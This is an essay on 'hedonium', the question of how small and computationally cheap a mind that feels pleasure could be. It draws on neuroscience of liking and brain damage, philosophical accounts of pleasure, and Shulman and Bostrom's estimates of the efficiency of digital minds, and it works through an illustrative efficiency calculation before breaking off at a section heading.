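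Hotspots also depend on each other. Kyle Smith and Berridge reported in 2007 that opioid stimulation of the accumbens hotspot increases liking only if the hotspot in the ventral pallidum takes part, and vice versa. Chemical systems are linked too. In *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, anandamide, a brain chemical that resembles the active ingredient of cannabis, raised positive reactions to an average of 128% of normal. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, abolished the increase but left ordinary liking unchanged when given alone. In that hotspot, at least, the extra pleasure that a designer of hedonium wants seems to need opioid signaling that ordinary pleasure doesn't.

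Murata and Berridge looked for the same kind of cooperation in their new hotspot. After DAMGO, they saw more Fos in the hotspots of the ventral pallidum and the orbitofrontal cortex. But they compared 22 regions with six rats in each group, and neither increase remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They found no significant increase in the accumbens hotspot. The earlier work gives better support than this experiment for the idea that all the hotspots form a single network.

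Rats do seem to need some parts of the brain for pleasure. Berridge and Robinson report that after damage to the ventral pallidum, even sweet foods make rats gape in disgust. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* compared nine rats with damage to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure usually associated with movement, to nine undamaged rats. The damaged rats made fewer positive reactions at every concentration of sugar. Their negative reactions were normal, so the damage hadn't just made their faces less mobile.

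### Learning and memory

The dopamine experiments don't tell us whether pleasure needs learning, because the rats could still learn. Rats with no connection between the brainstem and the forebrain are a better test. They never learn to gape at a sweet taste that made them sick, but they keep the basic reactions to tastes. Newborn babies also react to sweetness before they have had much chance to learn about it, though they are able to learn.

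The rats with disconnected forebrains, which have lost this ability to learn, are also the ones whose pleasure is most doubtful. Berridge and Robinson describe their remaining reactions as "simpler reflexes". To show that dopamine-depleted rats still had a real response to food, Berridge and Robinson showed that the response could change with experience, a standard that the rats with disconnected forebrains don't meet.

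The evidence on memory is better because it comes from people. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, studied patients with severe amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. As Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* describes, the patients watched sad film clips on one day and funny ones on another. They remembered few details, if any, five to ten minutes after the clips ended, but they were still sad or happy after 20 to 30 minutes. People with Alzheimer's disease show the same pattern.

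So a person can keep feeling happy without remembering why. The group was small, but the patients said how they felt, so we don't have to guess from their faces. To become happy, though, they first had to perceive and understand the films, and they could remember a scene long enough to get the joke. *Like a rolling stone* also points out that people with profound amnesia can still learn whether an experience was emotionally good or bad, even if they can't recall it. The patients had lost one kind of memory but kept several others, while Bostrom's program has none.

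### The cortex

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, does most of our reasoning. Some neuroscientists have claimed that the insula, a part of the cortex, is the sole source of human feelings. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013) tested this claim in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*. They studied a patient who had lost the insula on both sides to a herpes infection of the brain, and found every aspect of feeling intact. They suggest that feelings first arise below the cortex, and that the cortex repeats them and connects them to decisions and imagination.

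Emotional feelings have survived brain damage in other patients too. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes someone who was still emotionally aware of pain after damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala, a structure closely linked to fear. According to *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury*, people with amygdala damage have much the same everyday moods as everyone else. One woman without a working amygdala seemed to have lost only fear. But three patients with amygdala damage on both sides panicked when they inhaled carbon dioxide, so even fear can survive this damage.

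*Me, Myself and My Insula* argues that a faulty insula is likely to produce abnormal feelings and disrupt a person's sense of self. Its evidence includes reduced grey matter in the insula in people with depression, schizophrenia, addiction and other conditions. A patient who feels normally without an insula is a better test of whether the insula is necessary for normal feelings. But the two findings are compatible, because a faulty insula could disrupt feelings even if the insula isn't necessary for them.

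None of these patients had lost the whole cortex. The nearest human cases are babies with anencephaly, who lack most of the forebrain, and children with hydranencephaly, in whom fluid fills most of the space where the cerebral hemispheres should be. In 1973 Jacob Steiner reported that babies with anencephaly make the usual faces at sweet and bitter tastes. The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued in 2007 that children with hydranencephaly are conscious, partly because they smile and laugh at things around them. He and Barbara Aleman later surveyed caregivers of children with hydranencephaly, who described similar behaviour.

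A mother who has looked after such a child for years will notice signs of enjoyment that a visiting doctor would miss. But she has a strong motive to see feeling where there may be none, so it is hard to know how much weight to give her report. The children also often have some remaining cortex.

A long tradition also places felt emotion in the forebrain. *Differential Hemispheric Lateralization of Emotions and Related Display Behaviors* rules out the brainstem and hypothalamus as its source, and treats the work of the surgeon Wilder Penfield as important evidence. Penfield electrically stimulated parts of the forebrain in patients who were awake during surgery, and they reported emotions and vivid memories that seemed completely real. This shows that stimulating the forebrain can start an emotion in a person with a whole brain, but the feeling itself might happen elsewhere, since the current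 could have set off activity lower in the brain. In *Pain and other feelings in humans and animals*, Damasio and Damasio make the more modest claim that human feelings don't depend exclusively on the cortex. That seems about right, but these feelings might still need some of the cortex.

### Self and language

Patients who have lost the brain regions associated with self-awareness might help us learn about pleasure without a self. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, studied a man they call R. In 1980, a severe herpes infection of the brain extensively damaged his insula, anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex, which researchers have proposed as the basis of self-awareness. He also lost much of his memory and his senses of taste and smell.

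The researchers gave R a version of the mirror test often used on animals. They rubbed black eye shadow onto his nose while pretending to brush something off it, waited fifteen minutes so he would forget, and put him in front of a mirror. They also asked him to find himself in old photographs and tested whether he could tell his own actions from other people's. His basic sense of self was intact, and he still had a stable idea of what kind of person he was.

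The result is a problem for theories that locate the self in those regions. But it doesn't show that hedonium could do without a self, because R still had one. Philippi and colleagues assume that sentience requires a core form of self-awareness, which they trace to basic feelings of the living body. If they are right, a program with no self of any kind couldn't feel bliss. But they offer this as a working framework, and the experiment didn't test it.

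Meditators provide more direct evidence. In the absorbed states that Buddhists call *jhana*, they report intense pleasure with a weakened or almost absent sense of self. Brain-imaging studies of these states have very few subjects, sometimes only one. People who can enter the states reliably have usually practised for many years, so they may describe them in the terms they have learned. Anyone who later reports that *jhana* was blissful must have remembered it and recognized the memory as their own, so their capacity for a sense of self was still present, though perhaps less active.

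It is similarly hard to tell whether pleasure needs language. Rats and newborn babies have no language, so if their positive facial expressions are signs of pleasure, pleasure doesn't need it. But those expressions are our only evidence. We can be surest of pleasure in people who can tell us about it, and they all have language.

### Does anyone feel the "liking"?

All the rat experiments are open to the objection that a facial expression doesn't prove a feeling. Some reflexes are quite elaborate, and an animal could react to sugar just as Berridge describes while feeling nothing. This may be true of the rats with disconnected forebrains.

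Berridge and Robinson's partial answer is that a rat with an intact brain can change its facial reactions to sweetness. Positive reactions become more frequent when opioids are given in certain parts of the brain, and they turn into gapes once the taste has made the rat sick. Berridge and Robinson also cite studies in which people's own ratings fit the idea that opioids affect how pleasant food tastes. The facial reactions therefore probably track the brain's evaluation of how good the taste is, but a brain could make that evaluation without anything being felt.

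Berridge himself has helped show that people could seriously be thought to react positively to something without consciously feeling pleasure. Piotr Winkielman and Berridge describe experiments in which people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Thirsty people then poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after angry ones, yet reported no difference in how they felt. They may have had a feeling too faint to report, but Winkielman and Berridge take the reaction to be unconscious.

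Neuroscientists often don't need to know whether liking is conscious, for example when they study why rats overeat. For hedonium, this matters more than any other question. Suppose an engineer finds the smallest circuit that reacts to a signal as a rat's hotspots react to sugar, and makes a trillion copies. If unfelt liking is possible, that circuit could well lack the feeling, since whatever makes liking conscious presumably takes extra machinery.

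This objection is weaker against the evidence from human patients. The amnesic patients said they were happy, and Damasio's patient also seemed to have feelings, not just reactions. So we should be more confident that felt pleasure can survive without memories of events, or without an insula, than that it can survive without dopamine, even though the dopamine experiments were more thorough.

### Removing everything at once

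Even if all these results are correct, a designer may not be able to remove all the dispensable parts together. A person can survive losing one kidney, but not both. If Damasio and colleagues are right that feelings arise below the cortex and again within it, the brain may have a similar backup. Losing the insula may be harmless only because the lower structures are still there.

The rats also show that the effect of a large loss can't always be predicted by adding up the effects of smaller ones. A rat with damage to the ventral pallidum gapes at sugar, but a rat whose entire forebrain, including the ventral pallidum, is disconnected from its brainstem keeps the basic reactions to tastes. Berridge's explanation is that damage to the pallidum both removes a source of liking and releases disgust from its normal control.

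R's case comes closest to testing several losses at once, because he is missing much of his insula, medial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus. But he is still very far from a program that does nothing except feel bliss, since he has normal intelligence, most of the back half of his cortex, and an almost undamaged brainstem and thalamus. He also fell ill as an adult, after his brain had developed normally, though an engineer could perhaps ignore this because a program can start in a finished state.

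The confidence ratings below are for losing each function alone in an otherwise working brain, and they concern pleasure that someone feels.

| Function | Main evidence | Confidence that felt pleasure can survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for events | Amnesic patients stayed happy after forgetting the films that cheered them up (Feinstein and colleagues) | High, at least for a feeling that has already begun |
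| Insula | A patient who had lost it on both sides kept all aspects of feeling (Damasio and colleagues) | Fairly high, though from very few patients |
| Wanting | Rats with almost no dopamine ignored food but still "liked" sugar (Berridge and Robinson) | Moderate; high for "liking" that may be unfelt |
| Language | Rats and newborns react to sweetness | Moderate |
| Cortex as a whole | Taste reactions in anencephalic babies; caregivers' reports on children with hydranencephaly | Low to moderate |
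| Sense of self | Meditators' reports of bliss; R doesn't help, because his self survived (Philippi and colleagues) | Low |
| Learning | Rats with disconnected forebrains keep basic taste reactions, perhaps only as reflexes | Low |
| Perception | Hotspot drugs increased "liking" only when there was a taste to like (Murata and Berridge) | Low, unless an artificial signal can take its place |

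## What must be present for a state to count as pleasure?

How small a happy mind could be depends on what pleasure is, and philosophers disagree about that. An engineer therefore can't work out the minimum size from studies of damaged brains.

Suppose somebody writes a program that creates a variable called "happiness", sets it to the largest number the computer can store, and then loops forever. It would run on almost any chip. Few people would expect it to feel anything, but accounts of pleasure differ on why, and therefore on what the programmer would have to add to produce pleasure.

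### Four accounts of pleasure

Some philosophers think pleasure is a felt quality, a component of certain experiences much as redness is a component of others. A common objection is that pleasures don't seem to share any one feeling. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* repeats a joke that makes this point by comparing the pleasure of flowers with that of an orgasm. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives the felt-quality view some support by granting that conscious pleasure has a feel of its own, though a subtle one that people easily miss.

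If pleasure is a felt quality, the smallest happy mind might consist only of that quality. This account suits Bostrom's stripped-down program best, but it gives an engineer very little guidance on how to build it. Storing a large number doesn't seem likely to produce the quality, yet the account doesn't rule it out. The quality may also have to belong to another sensation, as loudness has to belong to a sound. In that case, the smallest happy mind would need at least one other sensation.

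Chris Heathwood (2007) argues in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* that a sensation is a pleasure if the one feeling it wants to be feeling it. This explains how a hot bath and a cold beer can both be pleasant though they feel very different. The desire presumably has to be for the sensation itself, since you might want to feel a twinge in a tooth only as a sign that the anaesthetic has worn off. The smallest happy mind would then have one sensation and a desire to be feeling it now, and the toy program has neither.

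On desire accounts, almost any sensation could count as pleasure if the mind feeling it wanted to feel it. An engineer could pick whichever sensation takes the least computation, say a faint hum, and build in an intense desire to feel it. Critics of these accounts think we want to feel pleasant sensations because they are already pleasant, so wanting a sensation can't be what makes it pleasant. If the critics are right, the engineer has made a mind that intensely wants to feel a hum but gets no pleasure from it.

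Peter Carruthers (2018) argues that valence is a representation of value. The pleasure of eating when hungry represents the food as good without requiring any concept of goodness, so a rat could have it too. In *On Valence*, Carruthers specifies that the value is adaptive value, roughly how much something helps an animal survive and reproduce. On this view, the smallest happy mind would need a state that represents something as good, and some circumstances would have to be better for that mind than others.

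The number in the toy program represents nothing, and because it never changes, it carries no information. The engineer could connect it to a sensor so that it rose whenever the computer's battery was charging, and it might then represent something a little like food. But hedonium's signal would stay at its maximum whatever happened, like a fuel gauge stuck on full. The gauge still represents the tank as full, even when the tank is empty, because engineers built it to measure fuel. If mental signals can keep their meaning in the same way, hedonium's bliss would permanently misrepresent its circumstances but could feel just as good. If they can't, locking the signal at its maximum would destroy the pleasure.

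*Pleasure and Desire* also treats pleasure as a representation of value, and adds that it can be unconscious. Its example is the reward signals that deep brain structures receive from the gut when sugar and fat arrive. Copying only the representation might therefore produce pleasure that is not felt, as copying Berridge's "liking" might.

Barlassina and Hayward, in *More of me! Less of me!*, propose that a pleasant experience is a command about itself, with the content "More of me!" In *Loopy regulations* (2019), they give the example of morning coffee, where the pleasure of the first sip motivates you to take another, which gives you another pleasant taste. A command needs something that can follow it, so on this view the smallest happy mind would have a part that responds to the experience by prolonging or repeating it.

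That part could be tiny. The toy program's loop already keeps the number where it is, so someone might claim that the program obeys its own command, but the same would be true of countless loops in ordinary software. Barlassina and Hayward can deny that such loops amount to pleasure because their theory is about which *experiences* are pleasant, and a loop isn't an experience unless something else makes it one. Heathwood's account starts from a sensation, so it also leaves open what makes a state an experience. An engineer who met either condition would still need a theory of consciousness, and those theories disagree even about whether the hardware matters.

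Some other philosophers who treat pain as a command think the command is about protecting the body, not about the pain itself. If pleasure works the same way, a mind with no body might have nothing for its commands to be about. The blog post *Valent Representation* starts from a simpler structure, a feedback loop in which a detector triggers a response that makes the trigger less effective. Pulling your hand away from a hot pan is an example. According to the post, pleasure takes more elaborate structures, but they all reduce to negative feedback. The toy program has no such feedback, and a state locked at its maximum can't regulate anything.

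None of these designs is close to a blueprint. *Mind and Value*, a list of research questions from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, notes that there are few well-developed theories of valence. It is not yet clear whether anyone can turn these theories into tests as specific as those that some theories of consciousness provide.

### Armstrong's semantic problem

In *Hedonium's semantic problem*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2015) discusses a program much like the toy one, which has a counter called "My_happiness" and repeatedly outputs the claim that it has ultimate happiness. Armstrong asks what would happen if the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings. The program would run exactly as before, but if its label made it happy, a universe full of copies would go from maximally happy to maximally painful. A change in English can't do that, so the label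 can't make anything happy.

Armstrong connects this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols, without understanding any of them, and concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Armstrong agrees that manipulating symbols can't produce meaning by itself, but disagrees with Searle about what is missing. He compares four cases:

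- Napoleon commands his troops at Waterloo.
- A robot takes Napoleon's place and thinks the same thoughts.
- A simulated Napoleon commands simulated troops.
- A Boltzmann brain, which is a brain that random physical fluctuations happen to assemble, emerges from the radiation of a black hole. For 24 hours it goes through exactly Napoleon's thoughts, by coincidence.

The symbols follow the same rules in the living Napoleon, the robot, the simulation and the Boltzmann brain. Searle would say that only the living Napoleon understands anything. Armstrong would include the robot and the simulation, because they can predict what will happen if they order a charge and then find out whether they were right. The Boltzmann brain's thoughts correspond to nothing around it. If Napoleon had never existed, we might not be able to tell what it was thinking about.

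Armstrong concludes that a program is happy only if its symbols couldn't just as well mean something else. He suggests three signs that they couldn't. The program should be able to make predictions. Its symbols should be related in such a complicated way that only one sensible interpretation fits them all. And each symbol should behave as we'd expect from its meaning, preferably without the programmers having arranged it. For example, a symbol for nostalgia should become active when the program sees a house like its childhood home.

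These requirements make the program large. Suppose its bliss involves a happy memory. Somebody could relabel the memory component "spatula", so the program has to store, retrieve and use so many memories that an outside analyst would have to conclude that "spatula" means memory. Or suppose its bliss involves expecting more happiness. An expectation has to allow for surprise, but a program that runs identically every time is either always right or always wrong. Armstrong thinks such a program no longer has an expectation. In the comments he argued that the minimum complexity should be above the human level, because the program needs both a mind and an environment rich enough to give its symbols meaning. He probably wouldn't object to a universe of very happy beings like this, though he isn't sure "hedonium" is the best description.

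Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, replied that Armstrong had mostly discussed intelligence and meaning, when the question was what subjective experience requires. He cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that a representation becomes conscious if, among other things, the whole system can use it, it seems to be happening now, and it belongs to an experienced world. Conditions like these might limit how densely anyone could pack pleasure into the universe. But Sotala saw no obvious reason they would require even human-level complexity, and thought an animal-level mind could probably be just as happy.

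Armstrong answered that such a mind wouldn't be an agent comparable to a human and experiencing happiness. Either hedonium has to be more complex than people expect, he said, or happiness doesn't require a high-level agent. Most advocates of hedonium already believe the second, so his answer gives them little reason to change their minds. He also acknowledged that his post was an argument and not a conclusion, and that we can't be certain how much mental machinery happiness needs.

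His examples are mostly about thoughts, such as memories and expectations, and Bostrom's program has none. Thoughts plausibly depend on the world outside the head. *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)* points out that a Boltzmann brain couldn't have beliefs about Barack Obama, even if it were in the same state as the brain of someone who did, because it has no causal connection to him. But suppose Napoleon had a toothache at Waterloo. His Boltzmann double has no tooth, yet it is natural to think it would be in pain. If so, feelings can exist without the connections to the world that give thoughts their meaning.

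Some philosophers would deny that the double is in pain. *Mind and Value* leaves open whether two physically identical brains could differ in whether they are conscious, and if so, which surroundings or history consciousness requires. Perhaps nearly every sophisticated agent except a Boltzmann brain would qualify, or perhaps only beings with the right evolutionary past. Armstrong's problem is more serious for anyone who agrees with Carruthers that pleasure is a representation of value, since a representation has to represent something. On the felt-quality view, Armstrong has given a good reason to ignore what a variable is called, but not much reason to think that bliss requires an external world.

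### Does pleasure take time?

If a program keeps repeating one moment of bliss, it isn't obvious whether it is happy for as long as it runs or only for a moment. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Andreas Mogensen imagines a similar case about pain. A mind comes into existence, feels a pain of constant intensity for one second, and vanishes. It remembers only the few milliseconds that it experiences as the present. In a second version, the same pain lasts two seconds.

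Suppose one pain lasts twice as long as another, and each time *t* in the shorter pain feels exactly like time 2*t* in the longer one. The mind could never tell which pain it was in. The longer pain still seems worse, because it feels the same at every moment and lasts twice as long. Mogensen expects his conclusions to hold for pleasure too, in which case an unchanging bliss that nobody remembers would be worth more the longer it lasted.

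Mogensen argues that how much pleasure or pain an experience contains depends on how long it lasts in clock time, not on how long it feels. Many people believe the opposite because of cases like the following. Tiny probes record everything Simone's nervous system does throughout her life, and after her death people simulate that life at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but they feel the same from the inside, which suggests that they contain equal amounts of pleasure. Mogensen replies that the runs are indistinguishable only if we match their moments by subjective time, which assumes what the case was meant to show. If we could match moments in any way we liked, a one-second pain and a two-second pain would also count as indistinguishable, although the longer one is worse.

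He also doubts that felt time would matter on the best theories of it. On one theory, time seems to slow down in a car crash because people's thoughts speed up relative to events. But faster thoughts don't in themselves make a pain worse, and a hedonium program has no thoughts to speed up. On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and felt time is the number of frames. If a mind's experience is continuous and counts as one frame, this theory wrongly implies that eight hours of pain are no worse for it than one second.

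Frame rate could matter if the frames had gaps of unconsciousness between them, because a faster rate might close the gaps. Let each frame last *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*. Closing every gap would multiply the pain by

1 + *y*/*x*

If frames last 10 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 40, there could be at most five times as much pain, and it would be worse only because it fills more clock time.

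If Mogensen is right, running a blissful program a million times faster wouldn't produce a million times as much pleasure per second. Shulman and Bostrom rely on the opposite view when they count fast digital minds among their super-beneficiaries. Mogensen hasn't proved that every theory of felt time will fail, and he presents his paper as a challenge to anyone who thinks a better one exists.

His example also doesn't show that a *frozen* program could feel pleasure. An experience can stay the same while the process producing it keeps running. If feeling depends on computation, a stopped program would feel nothing, because it isn't computing. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, leaves out how long the machine spends in each state, which might suggest that pausing it shouldn't matter. Mogensen thinks this only shows that the model is incomplete, since experience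 unfolds in time. He allows that consciousness might work like a liquid crystal display, which holds one image until the next refresh. A moment of bliss might then last as long as the machine actively held it, though a moment with no duration would add nothing to the total.

A looped moment is easier to handle on Mogensen's view, because the amount of pleasure does not depend on whether the loop is one long experience, with consciousness continuing from one pass to the next, or many short ones, with consciousness stopping after each pass. This holds provided that the feeling is equally intense and fills the same amount of clock time.

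### Bliss without boredom

Human pleasures tend to fade with repetition. Sometimes the response itself weakens through habituation, as when you stop noticing a perfume. Boredom adds an unpleasant feeling. A mind that remembers only a few milliseconds couldn't become bored with repetition, because it wouldn't know that anything was repeating. Habituation doesn't require remembering earlier experiences, so an engineer might have to remove it separately.

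On the felt-quality view, removing both seems harmless, because the same feeling continues. Heathwood's view has a similar result, because the sensation is still a pleasure as long as the mind wants its present sensation as much as it did before.

Removing the fading from pleasure is a larger change on Carruthers' account, where pleasure represents value, than on Barlassina and Hayward's. A tenth spoonful of sugar is usually worth less to an animal than the first, so a pleasure that never faded would misrepresent the sugar's value. For Barlassina and Hayward, a pleasure that didn't fade would keep commanding more of itself. A person who felt that way about coffee would find it hard to stop drinking it, but a hedonium program has nothing else it needs to do.

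## How much computation could an optimized mind save?

Nobody can measure the saving, because nobody knows the smallest program that would feel anything. But we can identify where a saving would have to come from and what would cancel it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes four shortcuts that his pleasure-maximizing AI might take. It could simulate only the brain's reward circuitry, simulate it coarsely, replace repeated calculations with stored answers, and let many minds share most of their machinery. These shortcuts reduce the number of operations needed to produce the pleasure without making it any stronger.

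### Bostrom's four shortcuts

If the AI simulates only reward circuitry, the saving depends on how much of the brain's computation happens elsewhere. If reward circuitry accounts for 1% of the total, leaving out the rest cuts computation by 99%. There is some reason to think that much of the brain could be left out. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, yet people who are totally blind seem just as aware as anyone else. But this approach fails if reward circuitry produces no feeling without the rest of the brain. The hotspots in rats seemed to amplify the pleasure of a taste, so simulating a hotspot without anything that signals a taste might save 99% of the computation but produce no pleasure.

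Coarse simulation saves computation on the parts that remain. A detailed model of a neuron tracks electrical currents across many parts of the cell. A coarse model might record only whether the neuron fires, or treat a thousand neurons as one unit with an average level of activity. If the coarse model produces the same outputs as the detailed one from the same inputs, the rest of the simulation runs as before.

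This assumes that pleasure depends on what the parts do for each other, not on how they do it or what they are made of. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, warns in *Replication Ethics* (2017) that consciousness might depend on a system's physical material as well as its organization. Kent adds that we don't even know whether a description of neurons and their connections is enough to explain how the brain functions. Engineers normally test a coarse model by comparing its behaviour with the original's, but a program that does nothing except feel bliss has almost no behaviour to compare.

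A computer can store the answer to a calculation in a lookup table and read it back whenever the same calculation comes up. For most minds, complete tables would be far too large. A table covering every 20-bit input has about a million entries, and one covering every 300-bit input would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a program that repeats one moment processes only a few inputs, so its table could be short.

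Lookup tables save arithmetic by using more memory, which may be a bad trade. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that arithmetic often isn't the bottleneck in brain modelling. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the connections in his brain simulation, so his computer regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step, doing more arithmetic to save memory.

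A table can also replace only so much computation before the feeling goes. For a program that repeats one moment, the table that saves the most computation would contain the whole moment, and the computer would then read out a record of bliss without computing it. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that an experience takes large numbers of basic operations, and that one logic gate or memory cell does far too little to produce one. A table that replaces a single multiplication should therefore preserve the experience, but a table for the whole moment replaces every operation the experience was supposed to depend on. Nobody knows at what point between these two cases the feeling would disappear, if it does.

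Sharing machinery saves the most when there are many similar minds. Suppose that 90% of the computation for one mind could serve any number of others, and that each mind needs the other 10% to itself. If one mind on its own costs 1 unit, the cost of *n* minds is

0.9 + 0.1*n*

A thousand minds then need 100.9 units of computation, about a tenth of what they would need separately. Adding more minds never takes the saving past a factor of ten, because each still needs its private 10%. This is a saving only if there really are a thousand minds, rather than one mind with a thousand small attachments.

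### Which super-beneficiaries get more pleasure from each operation?

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans do. Three of them, including preferences that take few resources to satisfy, matter mainly on theories of welfare other than hedonism. The other six are relevant to pleasure, but not all of them increase pleasure per operation.

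| Route | More pleasure per operation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reproduction | No | Each new copy needs its own operations |
| Low cost of living | No | Operations get cheaper, but a moment of pleasure takes just as many |
| Higher subjective speed | No | Operations increase at least as fast as subjective time |
| Hedonic skew (more time in pleasant states) | Yes | The same operations produce pleasure more of the time |
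| Hedonic range (stronger pleasures) | Yes, unless strength costs as much as it adds | Each moment contains more pleasure |
| Mind scale (larger or smaller minds) | Depends | Welfare may grow faster or slower than the cost of the mind |

Running a mind on little energy can still make a large practical difference. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as many months of life for the same energy, even if each digital mind does as much computing as a human brain.

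Running a mind faster doesn't reduce the computation it needs for each subjective year. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. A mind running at a thousand times normal speed would live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, but it would perform a thousand times as many operations. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that doubling the speed takes close to double the hardware at first. As speeds approach the limits of the technology, further increases take disproportionately more hardware, so the fastest minds would live fewer subjective years per unit of hardware than slower ones.

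All of this assumes that subjective time is what counts. If Mogensen is right that clock time counts, speeding a mind up makes it *less* efficient, because it uses more operations to fill the same hour, so an engineer should slow it down instead. At a thousandth of normal speed, a program would produce as much pleasure per hour with a thousandth of the operations, provided that it still felt anything. It would still occupy the same memory for the whole hour, so the engineer would save operations and energy but not memory. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between objective and subjective duration as an open question.

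Hedonic skew looks like the safest route. Human pleasures depend on other states, as enjoying food depends on hunger, and they fade with boredom and tolerance. Not everyone can enjoy high status. Shulman and Bostrom expect that engineers could loosen these restrictions in a digital mind. If a person feels real pleasure a tenth of the time and a digital mind feels it all the time, the digital mind gets ten times as much pleasure from the same computation. That is the most it can gain by this route, because there is no more time to fill.

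Stronger pleasures have no such obvious limit. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a few seconds in a fire but can't gain nearly as much from a few seconds of eating. An engineer wouldn't have to keep this imbalance, and could perhaps make pleasures as intense as the worst torments, or more so. This explains why human pleasure might fall short of what is possible, but not how much computation stronger pleasure would take. Shulman and Bostrom also argue that even if pleasure reaches its maximum when it takes up all of a mind's attention, a larger, "more conscious" mind could contain more of it. In that case, some of the extra pleasure would require a larger mind, which would take more computation.

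The best size for a mind depends on how its welfare grows with computation. Suppose a mind that uses *c* operations per second has welfare proportional to *c*ᵃ. With 10,000 operations per second available, an engineer could build one mind that uses them all or a hundred minds that use 100 each. If *a* is ½, the single mind has a welfare of 100 and the small ones have 10 each, or 1,000 in total. If *a* is 2, the single mind has a welfare of 100 million and the small ones have a million in total. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. They don't claim to know whether the best size is larger or smaller, though they note that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers seem to count extremely small systems as conscious.

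### A worked example

We can combine the routes that increase pleasure per operation in one formula:

welfare per operation = (*I* × *s*) / *c*

*I* is the intensity of the pleasure, where an ordinary human pleasure counts as 1. *s* is the share of time the mind spends in bliss, and *c* is the number of operations the mind needs to run for one subjective second. The formula leaves out suffering and any adjustment for moral weight. It also leaves out speed, because a mind that runs twice as fast performs twice as many operations and lives through twice as many subjective seconds in the same amount of time.

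For the human brain, *c* comes from Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He counts floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. He finds it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ of these per second would be enough to match the brain's performance at tasks, given the right software. He thinks 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. These figures cover only performance, so a computer that matched the brain's might still feel nothing. They are also not minimums, because a computer may not have to do the tasks the way the brain does.

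The number of neurons in each brain region is a poor guide to how much of this computation pleasure needs, because some neurons do much more computation than others. Most human neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, and most of those are tiny cells that each receive only a few connections. Leaving out the cerebellum would remove most of the neurons but probably much less of the computation. We also can't tell from a neuron count which regions pleasure needs.

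In the table below, only the 10¹⁵ is Carlsmith's. The other inputs are invented for illustration.

| | Person | Cautious design | Bold design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity (*I*) | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Share of time in bliss (*s*) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Operations per subjective second (*c*) | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| Welfare per operation | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Compared with the person | 1 | 10 | 100,000,000 |

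The cautious design keeps half of the brain's computation and has ordinary human pleasures five times as often as a human does. The bold design keeps only the reward circuitry, which is assumed to do a hundredth of the brain's computation. If coarse simulation, lookup tables and shared machinery each save another factor of ten, the bold design would need 100,000 times fewer operations than the brain.

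In the cautious case, most of the gain comes from spending more time in bliss. In the bold case, most of it comes from reducing the number of operations, which contributes a factor of 100,000, compared with 100 from intensity and 10 from time. The reduction in operations also accounts for most of the gap between the two designs, so people who disagree about how efficient hedonium could be mostly disagree about how much of a mind an engineer can remove.

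Carlsmith's uncertainty doesn't affect these comparisons, because each design uses a fixed fraction of whatever a brain needs, but it does affect how many minds a given computer could run. Carlsmith mentions a chip that cost about $10,000 and performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ignoring memory, that chip could run 10,000 minds of the bold design at once if a brain needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a million if it needs 10¹³, and a hundred if it needs 10¹⁷.

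The bold figure probably includes some savings twice. Carlsmith's estimates already leave out any biological detail that doesn't affect performance, so coarse simulation may not save another factor of ten. And if a pleasure a hundred times as intense takes a hundred times as much computation, the added intensity doesn't improve efficiency. With both corrections, the bold design is 100,000 times as efficient as a person.

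A much worse possibility is that one of the shortcuts removes the feeling. *I* is then zero, and the design produces no welfare. Someone who maximizes expected welfare might still prefer the bold design, even if they very strongly doubted that it felt anything. On the uncorrected figures, it is ten million times as efficient as the cautious design, although that factor is made up. If the cautious design certainly feels, the bold one therefore has the higher expected value as long as its chance of feeling anything is better than one in ten million.

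### Does a second copy add anything?

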